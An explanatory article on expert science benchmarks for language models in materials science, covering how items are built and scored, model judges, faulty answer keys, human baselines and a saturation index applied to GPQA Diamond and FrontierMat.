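# Expert science benchmarks for language models, and their saturation before research-level reasoning

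## What are expert science benchmarks, and which models do they test?

Expert science benchmarks are sets of questions that researchers use to measure how well language models perform in a field such as chemistry, physics or materials science. Answering them requires specialist training in that field. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The questions come from university examinations, textbooks, published papers and the working knowledge of specialists. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and laboratories use them to choose a model or to check one they are training.

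Many of these tests become saturated within a few years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated once the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably separate them. *MaScQA* (Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, 2023) tested three language models on 650 questions from India's graduate entrance examination in engineering. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, answered about 62% correctly. Three years later, *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same questions to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and to a version of it with extra training in materials science. They scored 94.8% and 94.9%, a difference of about one question. On 330 problems from materials research, their scores differed by 18.7 points.

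If a saturated benchmark measured what people cared about, its near-perfect scores mean that models can now do it. But people also read science benchmarks as evidence about research, where the answers are not yet known and the data are incomplete. A model that answers nearly every exam question in a field might predict experimental results well or poorly, and its exam score would be the same in either case. The problem is to find tests that distinguish these cases, and to work out how much the existing ones establish. Materials science is a useful field for studying this problem, because researchers there have built benchmarks of very different types since 2023 and several groups have trained models specially for the field.

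### Items, answer keys and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is called an item, and the answer key lists the answers that count as correct. Typically, a program sends each item to the model, extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with the key. Accuracy is the proportion of items the model answers correctly.

That figure can stand for two quantities. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Readers nearly always want to know the generalised accuracy. One model's lead on the benchmark may disappear in the wider population, since a different sample of questions might have favoured the other model.

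*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Psychologists, who faced the same difficulty with personality tests, use the term construct validity for how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure. For a science benchmark, the doubtful part is usually the phenomenon, since one might conclude from the same score that a model "knows undergraduate metallurgy" or that it "can do metallurgical research".

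Multiple-choice questions, which ask the model to select one or more options, are easy to score. But a model that picks at random among four options gets about a quarter of single-answer questions right, and the options contain information that a researcher in the lab would not have. The score also doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (Bajan and Lambard, 2025) graded multiple-choice answers by the selected letter alone, so a reply with a wrong calculation and the right letter earned the point.

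A numerical item requires a value, usually to a stated rounding. Guessing hardly helps, and a units error can lose the whole point. If a problem has several parts, the scoring program may split the reply into slots and compare each with the answer key. In *MatVerse*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) scored the calculation problems in OmniMatBench, a set of 3,171 materials questions, this way.

Free-form answers range from a sentence to a page, and no single wording is correct. Graders therefore use a rubric, a list of scoring points written by experts. The grader may be a person or another language model, called a model judge. Evaluators use model judges for convenience. Bajan and Lambard used GPT-4o to mark roughly 37,000 answers and checked its marks by hand for four of the models they tested. In its guide *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation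 and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to check any automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

Exact matching is still the usual way to score answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least part of the scoring, while 17.1% used model judges. Exact matching favours exam-style questions, meaning self-contained questions on established knowledge with one checkable answer.

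### Materials science and its measurements

Materials science studies how processing determines a material's structure and how structure determines its properties. Steel is the standard example. One MaScQA question describes a steel with 0.45% carbon by weight that cools slowly from 900 °C to just below 723 °C. At about 723 °C, austenite, the form the steel takes at high temperature, breaks down into two solids, one almost free of carbon and one rich in it. A student can calculate from the composition how much of each the steel will contain. How finely the two are mixed depends on the cooling rate and affects the steel's hardness.

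Chen and colleagues describe structure at three scales. Micro covers atoms, crystal lattices and their defects; meso covers grains, fibres, particles and pores; and macro covers a whole specimen or device. Engineers mostly care about the macro scale, but the causes often lie at the other two, so a typical question spans more than one scale. For example, how the yarns in a composite are braided determines how they share a load, and so how strong the part is.

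Since most of this structure is invisible to the eye, materials scientists rely on characterisation data, the measurements of what a material is made of and how it is arranged. A handful of techniques recur in the benchmarks:

- Scanning electron microscopy (SEM) sweeps an electron beam over a surface and produces an image of its particles, pores and fracture marks.
- Transmission electron microscopy (TEM) sends the beam through a very thin sample and can show detail down to rows of atoms.
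- X-ray diffraction (XRD) records the angles at which a sample scatters X-rays strongly; the pattern of peaks identifies the crystals in it.
- Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS), usually an attachment to an electron microscope, identifies elements by the X-rays they give off and can map where each one lies.
- X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS) measures the energy of electrons that X-rays knock out of a surface, which indicates the elements there and their chemical state.
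- Thermogravimetric analysis (TGA) weighs a sample as it heats up, so that a drop in the curve marks the loss of water, say, or a component breaking down.

Many current models accept images as well as text, and some benchmarks consist largely of questions about images. *MatQnA* (2025) has 1,010 items on X-ray diffraction (XRD), 861 on X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS) and 811 on scanning electron microscopy (SEM). *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) groups its tasks under processing, structure and property, the same chain as in the steel example.

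Questions about an image are often cross-modal, meaning that they require information from both the image and its accompanying text. One example in *MATRIX* (2026), a benchmark that comes with a training set, shows the diffraction patterns of four samples after pre-treatment at 600, 800, 900 and 1,215 °C. The patterns of the three samples treated at lower temperatures have only broad, weak features, as those of tiny or poorly ordered crystals do. The temperatures, which are needed to interpret the patterns, are in the text. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists combining data types, scales and experimental settings among the field's main difficulties.

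### General-purpose and science-trained models

The first language models for materials science, such as MatSciBERT, processed papers rather than chatting with users. Researchers tested them on tasks such as finding the names of materials in a text or sorting abstracts by topic. Zaki and colleagues compiled their exam questions because the field had few ways to test models that could answer questions.

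Most models now tested on these benchmarks are general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and open-weight families like Alibaba's Qwen. Developers first train these models on a very large mixture of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions. A science-trained model is a language model with further training on scientific text, problems or images. Developers rarely build one from scratch, partly because good materials data are scarce compared with general text. They adapt an existing model, usually by one or more of the following methods.

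Continued pretraining repeats the original training task, next-token prediction, on raw text from the field. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. They trained it on 10.9 billion tokens, 78.5% of them from materials papers. Another 20% was general text, mathematics and code, because in small trials without this "replay" the model's other abilities got worse as training went on.

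Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions paired with the desired answers, and it takes far less data. Chen and colleagues used about 133,000 examples. Only about 23,000 concerned materials, and the rest were meant to maintain general skills.

In distillation, a model is trained on the output of a stronger model, called the teacher. Zhu and colleagues relied heavily on this method. When they had a trustworthy answer to a problem, they had the teacher solve the problem without seeing the answer and kept only the solutions that reached it. For newly generated problems with no such answer, they had the teacher make ten attempts and added the problem to the training set if at least six agreed. This check is weaker than comparison with a trustworthy answer, because an error the teacher makes consistently will pass.

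Chen and colleagues use self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy receives a problem together with relevant evidence, while the copy in training receives only the problem. Training moves the second copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy, so that it learns to answer as if it had been given the evidence.

A model can combine these methods. Zhu and colleagues' MatVerse descends from Qwen3.5 by way of Intern-S2-Preview, which had already undergone continued pretraining on scientific material. The last stage was fine-tuning on 149,792 materials science examples, about four fifths of them with images. Any claim that training on science helped MatVerse therefore depends on which earlier model it is compared with.

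Makers of specialist models need a specialist test mainly to compare each model with the one it was adapted from. Before training their own model, Bajan and Lambard, at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, ran 15 existing models on the exam questions to get a baseline and to see which would be worth adapting. General benchmarks cannot replace such a test, but they are still needed to catch any loss of general ability. Makers also compare their models with large general-purpose ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that a compact specialist model is attractive because it is cheaper to run, provided that it keeps up with the large models in its own field. Checking that requires a materials test on which scores can still differ.

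### Where the questions come from

Benchmark builders get their items from four main sources and often mix them. Only a third of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues relied on a single source. The sources differ most in the reason for trusting the answer key.

Exams, textbooks and courses are the obvious source of benchmark questions, because teachers have already written them and checked the answers, and the level is known. MaScQA is of this type, as is *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,340 college-level problems from ten textbooks, 315 of them with an image. *MATRIX* draws partly on postgraduate coursework. The answers come from established teaching, so they are about as reliable as answer keys get, but the knowledge they test is old.

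A second way to write questions is to have a language model generate them from papers. This is fast, and it gets closer to the specialist literature than a textbook does. *MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a graduate-level benchmark built this way from papers published between 2000 and 2021. The instructions to its annotators describe typical faults of the method, such as questions that refer to "this study" without saying which, or that use a label for a compound that only the original paper defines. The answer key is whatever the paper reported, as the model understood it.

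Experts can also write the questions themselves, as they did for GPQA, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, combines experts' questions with material from exams and databases. For OmniMatBench, experts curated questions across 19 subfields, from welding to gemstones. Specialists can target points they know are difficult, but readers have to trust their judgement about both the difficulty and the answer.

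The last source is current research, where the answer key is something a study measured or concluded. FrontierMat is the main example in materials science. Each item describes a real study and gives part of its evidence. The model has to infer a withheld outcome, such as the compressive strength of a braided carbon-fibre composite, or judge which conclusions the evidence supports. Thirteen academic and industrial research groups contributed problems, some from unpublished work. Chen and colleagues selected the published sources, which date from 1998 to 2026, for relevance to what practitioners are working on now. If the original experiment was wrong, the answer key is wrong too.

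## How is a benchmark built from exams, textbooks and courses?

People who build exam-style benchmarks generally pick a source, extract the items, sort them by topic, choose an answer format, label the difficulty, check the answer key and set a scoring rule. Some choices that look clerical can change a score by more than the gap between a good model and a mediocre one. In one case below, changing the model that graded the answers roughly doubled the tested model's score.

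### Choosing a source and extracting the items

Reusing an existing exam takes the least work. For MaScQA, Zaki and colleagues collected past GATE papers in materials science and metallurgical engineering. IIT Kharagpur, one of the institutes that run the exam, publishes the official answer keys.

Textbooks take more work to turn into a benchmark. *MaterialBENCH* (2024) is a set of college-level problems and answers from university textbooks. Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) explain in *MaterialFigBENCH*, a later benchmark, that they chose two general textbooks for MaterialBENCH and rejected any devoted to one class of material, such as polymers, or one phenomenon, such as magnetism. Because MaterialBENCH was text-only, they also left out most problems on phase diagrams, the charts that show which solids and liquids an alloy contains at each temperature and composition. This is a large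 omission because metallurgy courses rely heavily on these charts.

MaterialFigBENCH has 137 problems that can't be solved without their figures. To avoid copyright trouble, the researchers reworded the problems and redrew the figures. They also replaced most of the real metals in the phase diagrams with invented ones, changing "Cu-Ag" to "MA-MB", for example, so that a model could not rely on memorized facts about copper and silver. They split most multi-part problems into separate items.

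For MatSciBench, Zhang and colleagues looked for widely used textbooks that had worked solutions and were accessible online. They scanned the pages with text-recognition software, ran a program to find the example problems, and had people correct the results with a language model's help. They kept only questions whose answer was a number (1,236 questions) or a formula (104). This excluded questions that ask for an explanation, such as why a weld cracked.

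MatSciBench seems to have also been called *MATRIX*. A page on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes a benchmark with that name, subtitled "Stress-Testing LLM Reasoning in Materials Science", which has 1,340 problems, 31 subfields and 315 image questions, exactly as MatSciBench does. The MATRIX benchmark described in the previous section, which has a training set and which McGrath and colleagues published in 2026, is a different one.

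Unlike the other benchmarks, *MSQA* takes its items from papers, and language models wrote them. *MSQA* grouped a large sample of papers by the similarity of their abstracts and took 300 from each of ten groups, so that the 3,000 papers would not all cover the same few subjects. GPT-4o summarised each abstract and proposed questions. It then received the paper's methods or results section, picked the question that best fitted that section and rewrote it to stand alone. Three models answered each question, and GPT-4o merged their answers into one reference answer of about 150 words.

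ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, took more human labour to build. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*. People wrote or compiled 1,039 of its 2,788 items by hand, and the other 1,749 are semi-automatic, many of them generated from chemical databases.

### Topics, answer formats and difficulty labels

Sorting questions by topic lets a benchmark's builders report where a model is weak. Zaki and colleagues chose 14 topics with the help of people who teach the subject, and two experts assigned each question to one topic, settling disagreements by discussion. Thermodynamics got 114 questions and atomic structure 100, so those two topics make up a third of the overall score. Zhang and colleagues let a question carry several labels. For example, a problem on finding the minimum yield strength of a spring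 steel counts under metals, mechanical properties and elastic failure. In MSQA, people labelled a sample of questions and GPT-4o labelled most of the rest. Nearly half of the questions, 818 of 1,757, fell under structure-property relationships, and 61 fell under material properties.

The answer format matters more. MaScQA has four types:

- 284 ordinary multiple-choice questions, 13 of them with more than one correct option;
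- 70 matching questions, which pair the entries of two lists and offer four possible pairings;
- 68 numerical questions with four options;
- 228 numerical questions with no options.

GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, correctly answered 77% of the first type, 93% of the matching questions, 50% of the numerical questions with options and 39% of those without. The types contain different questions, so format can't explain all of the difference in scores. MaterialBENCH allows a cleaner test of format because it has problems in free-response form and in multiple-choice form, which adds three wrong answers to the right one.

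Benchmark builders disagree about whether to use multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues left out answer options to prevent guessing. Mirza and colleagues argue that multiple choice doesn't reflect chemistry as people practise it, yet 2,544 of their 2,788 items use it. GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, is entirely multiple-choice. MSQA has a True/False version of every item, which is easy to score, but GPT-4o at first wrote far more true items than false ones. The builders therefore chose each answer first and had GPT-4o write a question to match, which gave 878 true items and 879 false ones.

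In ChemBench, an annotator judges each question's difficulty level and labels the skills it needs (knowledge, reasoning, calculation or intuition). Zhang and colleagues instead gave every MatSciBench question to six models and measured the length of the answers, on the theory that harder problems take more steps. They used each model's answer length to put the question in one of three difficulty classes, then took the majority class. This produced 766 easy, 365 medium and 209 hard questions.

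This is cheap and consistent, but the label measures how much models write, which is only a proxy for how hard a person would find the question. A tedious unit conversion may produce more text than a subtle one-line argument. The results are also somewhat circular, because all six models are among the eleven that Zhang and colleagues later tested. Their finding that every model does worse on the hard questions is partly a finding that models do worse where they write more.

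### Checking the key

Even a textbook answer key usually needs some checking, because text recognition can garble a number and changing a problem may change its answer. Yoshitake and colleagues had an expert verify every textbook answer and adjust it to the modified problem. For ChemBench, at least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question.

The MSQA builders had no existing answer key. They filtered out questions that depended on unstated context, first by keyword and then by expert review. To check the answers, they asked two doctoral students in materials science to judge 50 randomly chosen question-answer pairs for factual correctness, relevance and coherence, and reported that 92.86% met all three criteria. No whole number out of 50 gives that percentage, so the students may have judged fewer pairs. If the rate holds for the full set, about 125 of the 1,757 reference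 answers are faulty, but with such a small sample the true number could easily be half or double that.

That share of wrong keys hardly matters while models score 50%. It matters a good deal once they approach 90%.

### Scoring one answer

A single item shows what a scoring rule does. Most metals get stronger as their grains get smaller, because the boundaries between grains obstruct the movement of the defects that let a metal deform. The Hall-Petch relation puts this in a formula:

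yield strength = s0 + k/√d

Yield strength is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, d is the average grain diameter, and s0 and k are constants for the metal. The illustrative values here are s0 = 25 MPa, k = 0.11 MPa·m^0.5 and d = 10 micrometres. Because k is in units based on metres, d must be written as 0.00001 m, which makes √d about 0.00316. Dividing 0.11 by this gives 34.8 MPa, and adding 25 gives a yield strength of 59.8 MPa.

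Suppose the key is 59.8 and the question asks for MPa. Four replies fare as follows:

| Reply | Exact match with 59.8 | Within 5%, number only | Within 5%, after conversion to MPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.8 MPa | right | right | right |
| 60 MPa | wrong | right | right |
| 0.06 GPa | wrong | wrong | right |
| 25.0 MPa | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The last reply is wrong because it puts 10 into the formula without converting micrometres to metres. The other three are good answers. Exact matching rejects "60 MPa", which is arguably the best of them because s0 and k have only two significant figures and don't justify a third.

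MatSciBench uses the 5% tolerance. Zhang and colleagues also state the unit in the prompt and tell the model to leave it out of its final answer. A model that writes 0.06 has therefore ignored an instruction, so marking it wrong is at least defensible. If the prompt didn't state the unit, the same mark would penalise a correct answer.

A tolerance also lets some errors through. Any answer from 56.8 to 62.8 MPa passes here, so a model could take the grain size to be anywhere between about 8.5 and 12 micrometres and still be marked correct. That range is wide if the item was meant to test reading the grain size off a micrograph.

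No single tolerance suits every quantity. In one MaterialFigBENCH item, the model reads a line on a logarithmic plot and calculates two numbers that describe how fast one metal diffuses through another. Yoshitake and colleagues worked out how much careful readers' answers could differ. The activation energy could fall anywhere between 185.7 and 198.5 kJ/mol, about 3% either way, while the other number could differ by a factor of four. A flat 5% tolerance would be about right for the first but far too narrow for the second, so they set a range for each item by hand. Where the figure states the values outright, they required an exact answer with the right number of significant digits.

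An expert did all the marking for MaterialFigBENCH. Zaki and colleagues had planned to extract answers automatically, but did it by hand because the models did not always follow the requested format.

### Marks, partial credit and model judges

A benchmark's score also depends on how it counts wrong answers. The accuracy figure for MaScQA includes no penalty for them, while the GATE exam itself deducts a third of a question's marks, except on numerical questions without options. When Zaki and colleagues applied the exam's rules to questions from the 2020 to 2022 metallurgy papers, GPT-4 earned 42.7% of the marks, compared with 62% accuracy on the whole benchmark. ChemBench also gives no credit for partly correct answers.

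Long answers can't be scored this way, so the MSQA builders used GPT-4o as a judge. It compared each reply with the reference answer and rated it correct, mostly correct or incorrect, and the first two counted as right. GPT-4o agreed with human graders about 77% of the time. To save money, the builders also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 46.4% when judged by GPT-4o and 92.3% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 60.5% to 96.1%. The smaller judge tended to accept long or vague answers, and it missed factual errors that GPT-4o caught.

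GPT-4o wrote MSQA's questions, merged the reference answers and graded the replies. Any factual error it makes could pass through all three stages and raise the score of a model that makes the same error.

### OmniMatBench, where the scoring sets the difficulty

In *OMNIMATBENCH* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the best of 13 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.372 out of 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.347 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 0.324. These were among the strongest models available in spring 2026, yet their scores are about half what weaker models got on MatSciBench's text questions a year earlier. Much of the material is of the same kind as MatSciBench's, and some of the printed items still carry labels such as "Example 4.5".

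Eight doctoral students, 60 student annotators and five professors built the set. For each problem they wrote a file recording its source, how they had adapted it and how to solve it. A language model checked the files for consistency, and then experts reviewed the items. The set has 1,261 questions with free-form answers and 1,910 calculations in 19 subfields. The mix varies widely by subfield. Nanomaterials has 87 calculations and only 11 free-form questions, but the two kinds count equally, so those 11 questions make up half of its score.

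For the free-form questions, experts listed the key points a good answer should contain. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counts the points in a reply and how many of them match the list. Precision is the share of the reply's points that match, recall is the share of the expert's points that the reply covers, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expert list has eight points and a reply makes ten, five of which match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.625 and F1 is about 0.56. Leaving out four of the unmatched points would raise F1 to 0.71. The higher score is sensible if those points were padding, but they might be true and relevant points that the expert didn't think of. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may undervalue such points. Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.576 and a precision of 0.481, so its replies tended to cover more than half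 of the expert's points, but more than half of the points they made were not on the list.

Liu and colleagues compared the judge's scores with experts' scores on a tenth of the answers. The two sets of scores ranked the answers very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.93 for F1), but differed by 0.122 on a typical answer. Errors of that size mostly cancel out over a thousand answers, unless the judge favours one model's style. Such a bias could matter, because the top three models are only 0.02 to 0.05 apart.

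The calculations are scored more strictly. The scoring program tidies the formatting, then computes the proportion of all slots that match the key exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 30.1% of the slots and averaged an F1 of 0.443 on the free-form questions. Its overall score of 0.372 is the mean of the two.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues print ten items that GPT-5.5 got wrong, as examples of the kinds of error models make. In four of the ten, at least one reply that lost its point was right:

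- A question about heat-treating a forging die asks for the total time in minutes and again in hours and minutes. The model's "9 h 40 min" failed because the key has "9 hours 40 minutes".
- One question asks for the square root of 0.000245 to four decimal places. That is 0.0157, as the model answered, but the key has 0.0156.
- A table lists the electric potential of DNA particles as a chemist adds a positively charged polymer, and the question asks at what ratio of polymer to DNA the charge reaches zero. The potential is still negative at a ratio of 1.49 and positive at 2.99. The model interpolated and answered 2. The key has 1.
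- A bending test breaks an alumina rod 2 cm thick at a stress of 400 MPa, and the question asks for the force. The standard formula gives about 12,566 newtons, the model's answer. The key has 4.2 newtons, roughly the weight of a can of soup, because its author entered the stress as 400,000 instead of 400,000,000 pascals and divided by an extra factor of three.

The alumina item has other problems. The question doesn't specify a unit. The model gave the stiffness as 370,370, which is correct in MPa, but the key has 370, which is correct in GPa. The key for the last part is a 35-word sentence that no reply is likely to match exactly.

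Two more of the ten items have answer keys that contradict their own printed working. In one, the sum comes to −12 but the key is 12. In the other, the working gives 15.69 × 10³ J/mol but the key is 1569.00. The second item may also have a more serious fault. It describes an aluminium sample held at 0 °C for 95 minutes and then warmed to 22 °C, and the working uses a reading at 100 minutes as though the sample had been warm throughout. If time was measured from the start, the sample had been warm for five minutes at that point, which is how the model read the graph.

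Liu and colleagues picked these items because the model and the key disagreed, so the sample is bound to overrepresent bad keys and is no basis for estimating what share of the 1,910 calculations has a faulty key. Still, all ten had passed both the automatic check and the expert review, and Liu and colleagues didn't notice the faulty keys when they selected the items as examples of model failure.

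Liu and colleagues gave four models the correct formulas for a sample of 458 questions. Scores rose by about 10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5 to 6 for the others, but the best was only 35.6%. They conclude that models struggle to apply materials knowledge even when they have it. That may be so, and some of the errors the paper prints, such as misapplying a formula to a phase diagram, are real mistakes by the models. But a model that knew the formulas perfectly would also lose points to unstated units, rounding and wrong answer keys, and the experiment can't separate these causes. GPT-5.5's score fell from 27.7% to 19.1% on 150 questions when it could run Python code, which suggests that arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

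### Who the human reference group was

Liu and colleagues report a human score of 0.311, which three of the models beat. Two doctoral students with a background in materials science answered a random subset of the questions without language models or external computational tools, and the same strict program marked their calculations. Liu and colleagues don't say how many questions the students answered, and they warn that beating this score does not mean a model surpasses human experts.

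The warning is right. No materials scientist specializes in all 19 subfields. Some questions require answers to four decimal places, which is unreasonable to expect without a calculator. When the answer key is wrong, a student who answers correctly loses the point, as GPT-5.5 did.

Other benchmarks have chosen different people for the human comparison. Zaki and colleagues compared GPT-4 with everyone who sat the real exam, all of whom had prepared for it. In 2021 the average candidate got 28.7 marks and GPT-4 got 42.86, below the qualifying mark of 48.5. For ChemBench, 19 chemists answered questions from a 236-item subset, with web search allowed for some of them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. On questions from a German certification exam on restricted chemicals, the chemists got 3% and GPT-4 got 71%, a gap that presumably reflects memorised regulations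 more than understanding of chemistry. On GPQA, human experts average around 65%, according to *MolProphecy*, a paper on predicting molecular properties.

A low human score can mean that the questions are hard, that the test-takers were poorly chosen, or that the scoring rejects good answers. There is evidence for all three on OmniMatBench. One could separate these causes by giving each subfield's questions to its own specialists, with their usual tools, and having other specialists mark the answers by hand in addition to the program's marking. If the answers did well when marked by hand but badly when marked by program, the low scores would be mostly due to the automatic scoring.

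Liu and colleagues class a benchmark as difficult if the best model scored below 50% when the benchmark came out, and they describe OmniMatBench as far from saturated. The models' scores differ, so the test can still rank them. But "far from saturated" also implies that scores could rise well above 0.372, and nobody has measured what score perfect answers would get.

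## When is a benchmark saturated, and how quickly does it happen?

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both too close to tell apart and near the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

LiveBench, a general benchmark with regularly updated questions, appears to have stagnated. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.09 points of each other.

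A stagnated benchmark can become useful again. If all current models share a weakness, a new kind of model may overcome it and pull ahead. But stagnation can also come from the benchmark itself, for instance if it has too few questions or faulty ones, and then better models won't help. These cases are hard to distinguish from each other or from saturation because nobody knows the ceiling in advance. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling. This puts the top model at the "ceiling" of every benchmark, so in practice their measurements show only whether the top models' scores are close together.

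A benchmark can still distinguish between models after they reach human level, as happened with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most people report scores on a subset, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA. OpenAI's o1 passed that mark with 73% on the leaderboard in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Later models climbed another 22 points, and the benchmark could still rank them for most of that climb.

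The human figures are unreliable too. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another leaderboard, lists scores of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts on the 198 Diamond questions. The 34% can't be right for those questions. If at most one of three non-experts answered each one correctly, their average is at most 33.3%. The figure presumably describes a larger set of GPQA questions, and the 65% may too. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition partly because researchers measure them inconsistently.

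### The saturation index

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, so it has a margin of error. If each of n questions is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues build their saturation index on this formula:

1. Replace n with a smaller "effective" size, n_eff = n^0.5.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap between the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5: SE = √(s1(1 − s1)/n_eff + s5(1 − s5)/n_eff).
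3. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s1 − s5)/SE.
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

S is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high, and they count both as saturated. An S of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors.

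On 1 September 2026 the top five models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (95.45%), GPT-5.6 Sol (95.20%), Grok 4.6 (94.70%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (94.44%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (93.94%). The first and the fifth are three questions apart. With 198 questions, the effective size is 14.07, and the rest follows:

SE = √(0.9545 × 0.0455/14.07 + 0.9394 × 0.0606/14.07) = 0.084

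R = (0.9545 − 0.9394)/0.084 = 0.18

S = exp(−0.18²) = 0.97

This is very high saturation. Vals AI came to the same conclusion and has archived the benchmark, so it no longer runs it on new models. Twenty-six models on the leaderboard score above 90%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scores half a point higher than Claude Fable 5.1, which costs almost seven times as much per token. Either the cheaper model is as good at graduate-level science as the expensive one, or the benchmark can no longer show the difference.

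### The same index on FrontierMat

On FrontierMat, the set of 330 problems from materials research, the five general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues compare score 53.7% (GPT-6 Astra), 51.4% (GPT-6 Sol), 47.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 47.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 45.0% (GLM-5.3). The gap between first and fifth is 8.7 points, nearly six times the gap on GPQA Diamond. But the effective size is only 18, which gives a standard error of 16.5 points, an R of 0.53 and an S of 0.76, so FrontierMat is already highly saturated by the index.

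Using all 330 questions instead of the 18 gives a standard error of 3.9 points and an S of about 0.007, in the lowest of the five categories. The table shows both versions for FrontierMat and GPQA Diamond. It also includes MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems that Akhtar and colleagues use as an example of very high saturation.

| Benchmark | Questions | First (%) | Fifth (%) | S with n^0.5 | S with full n |
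|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 2025 models | 500 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond, 2025 models | 198 | 87.7 | 82.9 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2026 | 198 | 95.45 | 93.94 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| FrontierMat | 330 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 0.76 | 0.007 |

Neither column is satisfactory. In the n^0.5 column, FrontierMat is in the same category as GPQA Diamond in 2025, although the best FrontierMat score is just over 50%. In the full-n column, MATH-500 is barely saturated, even though the top five models all score above 98% on it.

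Akhtar and colleagues shrink n because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the raw number the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. This reason is more practical than statistical. A better one is that some errors don't shrink as a test gets longer. Changing the prompt or settings can shift a model's score by several points however many questions there are. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the full-n formula implies, but there is no particular reason to think the square root is the right correction.

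When Akhtar and colleagues recomputed the index with the full n, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they used the third-best model instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.9, and most of the moves were to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks with each other, but a coarse way to judge a single benchmark, because the category can depend on the chosen parameter.

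GPQA Diamond also shows that progress can continue after the index is high. S is already 0.88 with the 2025 scores that Akhtar and colleagues list. (It would be 0.80, still in the "high" category, with the 564 questions they record for the benchmark.) The best score has since risen by more than eight points.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every answer as right or wrong, but FrontierMat gives half a point to an answer that includes some of the correct options and no wrong ones. Half points make scores less variable than all-or-nothing marking does, so the formula overstates the error. Chen and colleagues estimated the error directly by rescoring the models on 10,000 random resamples of the problems. Their 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra, 48.9 to 58.4, implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 from the formula with the full n. The models are therefore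 slightly easier to tell apart than the table suggests.

More seriously, the formula does not account for the fact that all the models answer the same questions. It treats their scores as though each model had been given its own random set, which could happen to be easier than the others'. But questions that are hard for one model are generally hard for the others. All five models solved 105 of the FrontierMat problems and none solved another 129, so only the remaining 96 can separate them on exact answers.

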